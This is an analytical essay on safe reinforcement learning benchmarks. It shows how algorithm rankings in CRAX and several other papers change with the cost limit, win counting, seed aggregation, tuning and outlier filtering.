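Tomilin and colleagues summarize CRAX by counting each algorithm's wins across 24 combinations of task and level. An algorithm wins a combination if it has the highest return of any safe policy. The last column of the table, calculated from their printed results, divides each safe policy's return by the winner's return, gives unsafe policies zero, and averages over all 24 combinations.

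| Algorithm | Wins | Share of combinations where safe | Average share of the winner's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 0.58 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 0.40 |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 0.30 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 0.55 |
| PPO, no constraint | 2 | 12% | 0.12 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with PID | 1 | 79% | 0.48 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 50% | 0.39 |
| Sauté RL | 1 | 25% | 0.18 |

Tomilin and colleagues call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest baselines. The win counts support this, but PPO-Lagrangian was safe more often than either, and its average share of the winner's return was nearly as high as P3O's. FOCOPS won all three levels of Point Push but earned less than a fifth of the winner's return on every level of Humanoid Velocity, Walker Pathway and Spider Lift. Counting wins favors an algorithm like this over one that usually comes second or third.

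Unconstrained PPO has as many wins as PPO-Lagrangian even though it ignores cost. It was safe in only three combinations and won two of them, Walker Pathway at level 2 and Humanoid Height at level 1. The budget hardly restricts agents on those two tasks, so these wins are evidence of PPO's ability to earn reward but very little evidence of its safety.

A win also counts the same however small the winner's return. P3O won the hardest level of Spider Lift with a return of 0.1. Excluding that level of Spider Lift lowers P3O's average share of the winner's return to 0.56 and raises PPO-Lagrangian's to 0.57, which reverses their order.

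Adding or removing an algorithm can reverse the order of two others. PPO-Lagrangian has two wins and CRPO has three. If FOCOPS were removed from the comparison, three of its six wins would go to PPO-Lagrangian, two to P3O and one to the PID version. PPO-Lagrangian would then lead CRPO by five wins to three, even though neither algorithm's results had changed.

### Moving the limit

Under the CRAX rule, a policy gets no credit for return once its cost reaches 25. On the first level of Point Goal, FOCOPS exceeds that limit by 0.1, so it drops from first place to fifth at best, behind a fixed-penalty policy with a return of 27.1.

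Changing the limit while keeping the trained policies the same shows how much the overall ranking depends on the limit. The table shows the wins recounted from the printed results.

| Algorithm | Cost below 20 | Below 25 | Below 26 | Below 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | 0 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| CRPO | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
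| Sauté RL | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO, no constraint | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with PID | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No safe policy | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the limit by 1 brings CRPO level with FOCOPS, because two of CRPO's policies had costs of 25.0 and 25.3. At a limit of 31, CRPO has the most wins. It gains two of them on Humanoid Velocity, where its costs were 29.0 and 30.0 and its returns were well above those of every policy with a cost under 25.

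Lowering the limit to 20 eliminates all of FOCOPS's wins and more than doubles PPO-Lagrangian's. This comparison is somewhat unfair to FOCOPS, which was trained for a limit of 25 and came close to it on the tasks it won. A version trained for 20 might win them again. The recount is more relevant to someone choosing between existing policies than to someone planning to train a new one.

In a smaller comparison from 2026, a different method wins at each limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* compares methods that have to infer the cost function with a version of PPO-Lagrangian that receives the true costs. One experiment used a limit of 20 on every task, with the following results for a navigation task.

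| Method | Return | Mean cost | Limits at which it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLSF | 5.78 | 8.20 | From 8.20 to just under 18.50 |
| PbCRL, the paper's own method | 23.41 | 18.50 | From 18.50 to just under 20.70 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with true costs | 23.50 | 20.70 | From 20.70 to just under 26.97 |
| PPO-BT | 24.26 | 26.97 | 26.97 and above |

PbCRL ranks first if the limit is applied strictly. With a tolerance of 1, PPO-Lagrangian would rank first by 0.09 in return. The two methods practically tied, while RLSF was much more cautious and PPO-BT went well over the limit for little extra return.

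A strict limit can also remove the differences a benchmark is supposed to measure. On two harder tasks in the same experiment, pushing a box and pressing buttons, every method's return fell to near zero, and the paper concludes that the methods' abilities had become indistinguishable. It therefore prefers a separate limit for each task, in proportion to its difficulty. This makes comparisons more informative, but it also lets researchers pick limits that suit their own method. Fixing the limits before training, or reporting results at several limits, would reduce that risk.

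Some policies have costs so far from the limit that changing it slightly wouldn't affect whether they count as safe. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents that adapt to new tasks from recent experience, without further training. A method called Safe Meta had a higher return than the paper's own method, Q-Barrier, but its average cost was around 6 when the budget was 1. Safe Meta therefore ranks above Q-Barrier on return alone, but below it when safe methods are ranked first.

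A ranking that puts safe methods first still produces a winner when no method is useful. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports results for two methods trained for 3 million steps on the CarButton task, with a cost limit of 25. One had a return of −1.6 and a cost of 4.0, and the other had a return of 0.8 and a cost of 58.8. The first ranks higher because only it meets the limit, but its negative return means that it made no useful progress on the task. If the limit were 60, both would meet it and the second would rank higher, although its return is also close to zero.

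Choosing the method with the highest return within a cost budget also ignores how far below the budget each method stays. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) introduces a method that aims to avoid violations at every step, and compares it with methods that only keep expected cost below a budget. The new method's cost was close to zero, as expected from its objective, but this rule treats that cost the same as one just under the limit. Comparing the share of episodes without a violation, which the paper also reports, would reflect the method's extra caution.

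The way researchers combine results across seeds can change rankings, just as moving the limit can. On Walker2d, Tetteh and Fleming's OQ-SAC had a higher average return than SAC-Lagrangian and an average tail cost within the limit, so it would win if the limit applied to the average over seeds. But they require every seed to be tail-safe, and one OQ-SAC seed is not, so SAC-Lagrangian is the best safe method on the task.

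Requiring every seed to pass makes sense for safety, but it penalizes methods tested on more seeds. OQ-SAC had five seeds on Walker2d and SAC-Lagrangian had three. If each run of a method has an 80% chance of passing, three runs will all pass 51% of the time and five runs will all pass 33%. A fair comparison needs the same number of seeds for each method.

### Reversals caused by tuning

Rankings can also change when researchers train new policies with different settings, rather than score the same policies differently. Tomilin and colleagues tested this on the first level of Point Push, using three seeds and 300 million steps. The table gives returns, with costs in parentheses, and the winner under their cost limit of 25.

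| Settings | FOCOPS | P3O | PPO-Lagrangian | PID version | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.3 (24.2) | 34.0 (25.3) | 25.3 (24.6) | 31.4 (25.2) | FOCOPS |
| No entropy bonus | 53.5 (26.4) | 9.8 (24.6) | 4.7 (24.6) | 4.0 (21.1) | P3O |
| Larger entropy bonus | 29.3 (24.8) | 74.5 (25.7) | 70.1 (25.0) | 69.7 (24.9) | PID version |
| PPO clip range of 0.1 | Not applicable | 82.1 (25.9) | 81.2 (24.9) | 81.4 (25.1) | PPO-Lagrangian |

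The entropy bonus encourages exploration by rewarding the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. FOCOPS doesn't use PPO's clipping, so the last row compares the other three methods with FOCOPS's standard result.

Each of the four settings has a different winner, but tuning doesn't explain all of the reversals. Removing the entropy bonus slightly raised FOCOPS's return, and FOCOPS lost to a policy with less than a fifth of that return only because its cost rose to 26.4, which is over the limit. If the limit were 27, FOCOPS would win the first two rows and P3O the last two. The one remaining reversal would come from tuning, since the larger entropy bonus and the smaller clip range both more than double P3O's return.

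Tomilin and colleagues report that the smaller clip range lifts all three PPO-based methods above FOCOPS. This is true for return, but under the benchmark's own rule only PPO-Lagrangian overtakes FOCOPS, because the other two exceed the limit.

FOCOPS also improves with tuning. In separate runs of 500 million steps, relaxing its limit on update size raised its return on the task from 52.8 to 71.2, with a cost of 24.0. That is still 10 points below PPO-Lagrangian's 81.2, compared with a gap of 31 points between PPO-Lagrangian with the smaller clip range and FOCOPS with standard settings. FOCOPS's win on this task in the main results is therefore weak evidence that it suits the task better. The standard settings came from software tuned for unconstrained walking and running, and they happened to suit FOCOPS better than its competitors.

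Costs changed much less than returns in these tests because the Lagrangian methods and FOCOPS adjust to the measured cost. A method with a fixed penalty doesn't adjust this way. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents learn from images in a first-person video game, reports that PPO with a fixed penalty had the highest return of any safe method on two tasks. But it also reports that the method can't be set to meet a given cost budget, and that finding the right penalty weight takes slow and laborious trial and error. A table of final results doesn't show the effort spent on that tuning.

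Published descriptions of an algorithm can conflict for several reasons. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, which accompanies a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, describes P3O as relatively conservative because its training costs exceeded the limit less often than PPO-Lagrangian's. In CRAX, P3O had the highest cumulative excess on most of the tasks compared. Both could be true of the same runs if P3O exceeded the limit rarely but by a lot. However, the two comparisons also used different tasks, code and training lengths, so the choice of measure may not explain the disagreement.

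OmniSafe's charts leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. This makes the typical pattern easier to see, but it can remove the most dangerous episodes from a safety comparison. If 99 episodes each have a cost of 20 and one has a cost of 1,000, the mean is 29.8 and the standard deviation is about 98, so the filter removes the 1,000-cost episode. The mean then falls to 20, and a policy that exceeded a budget of 25 appears to meet it.
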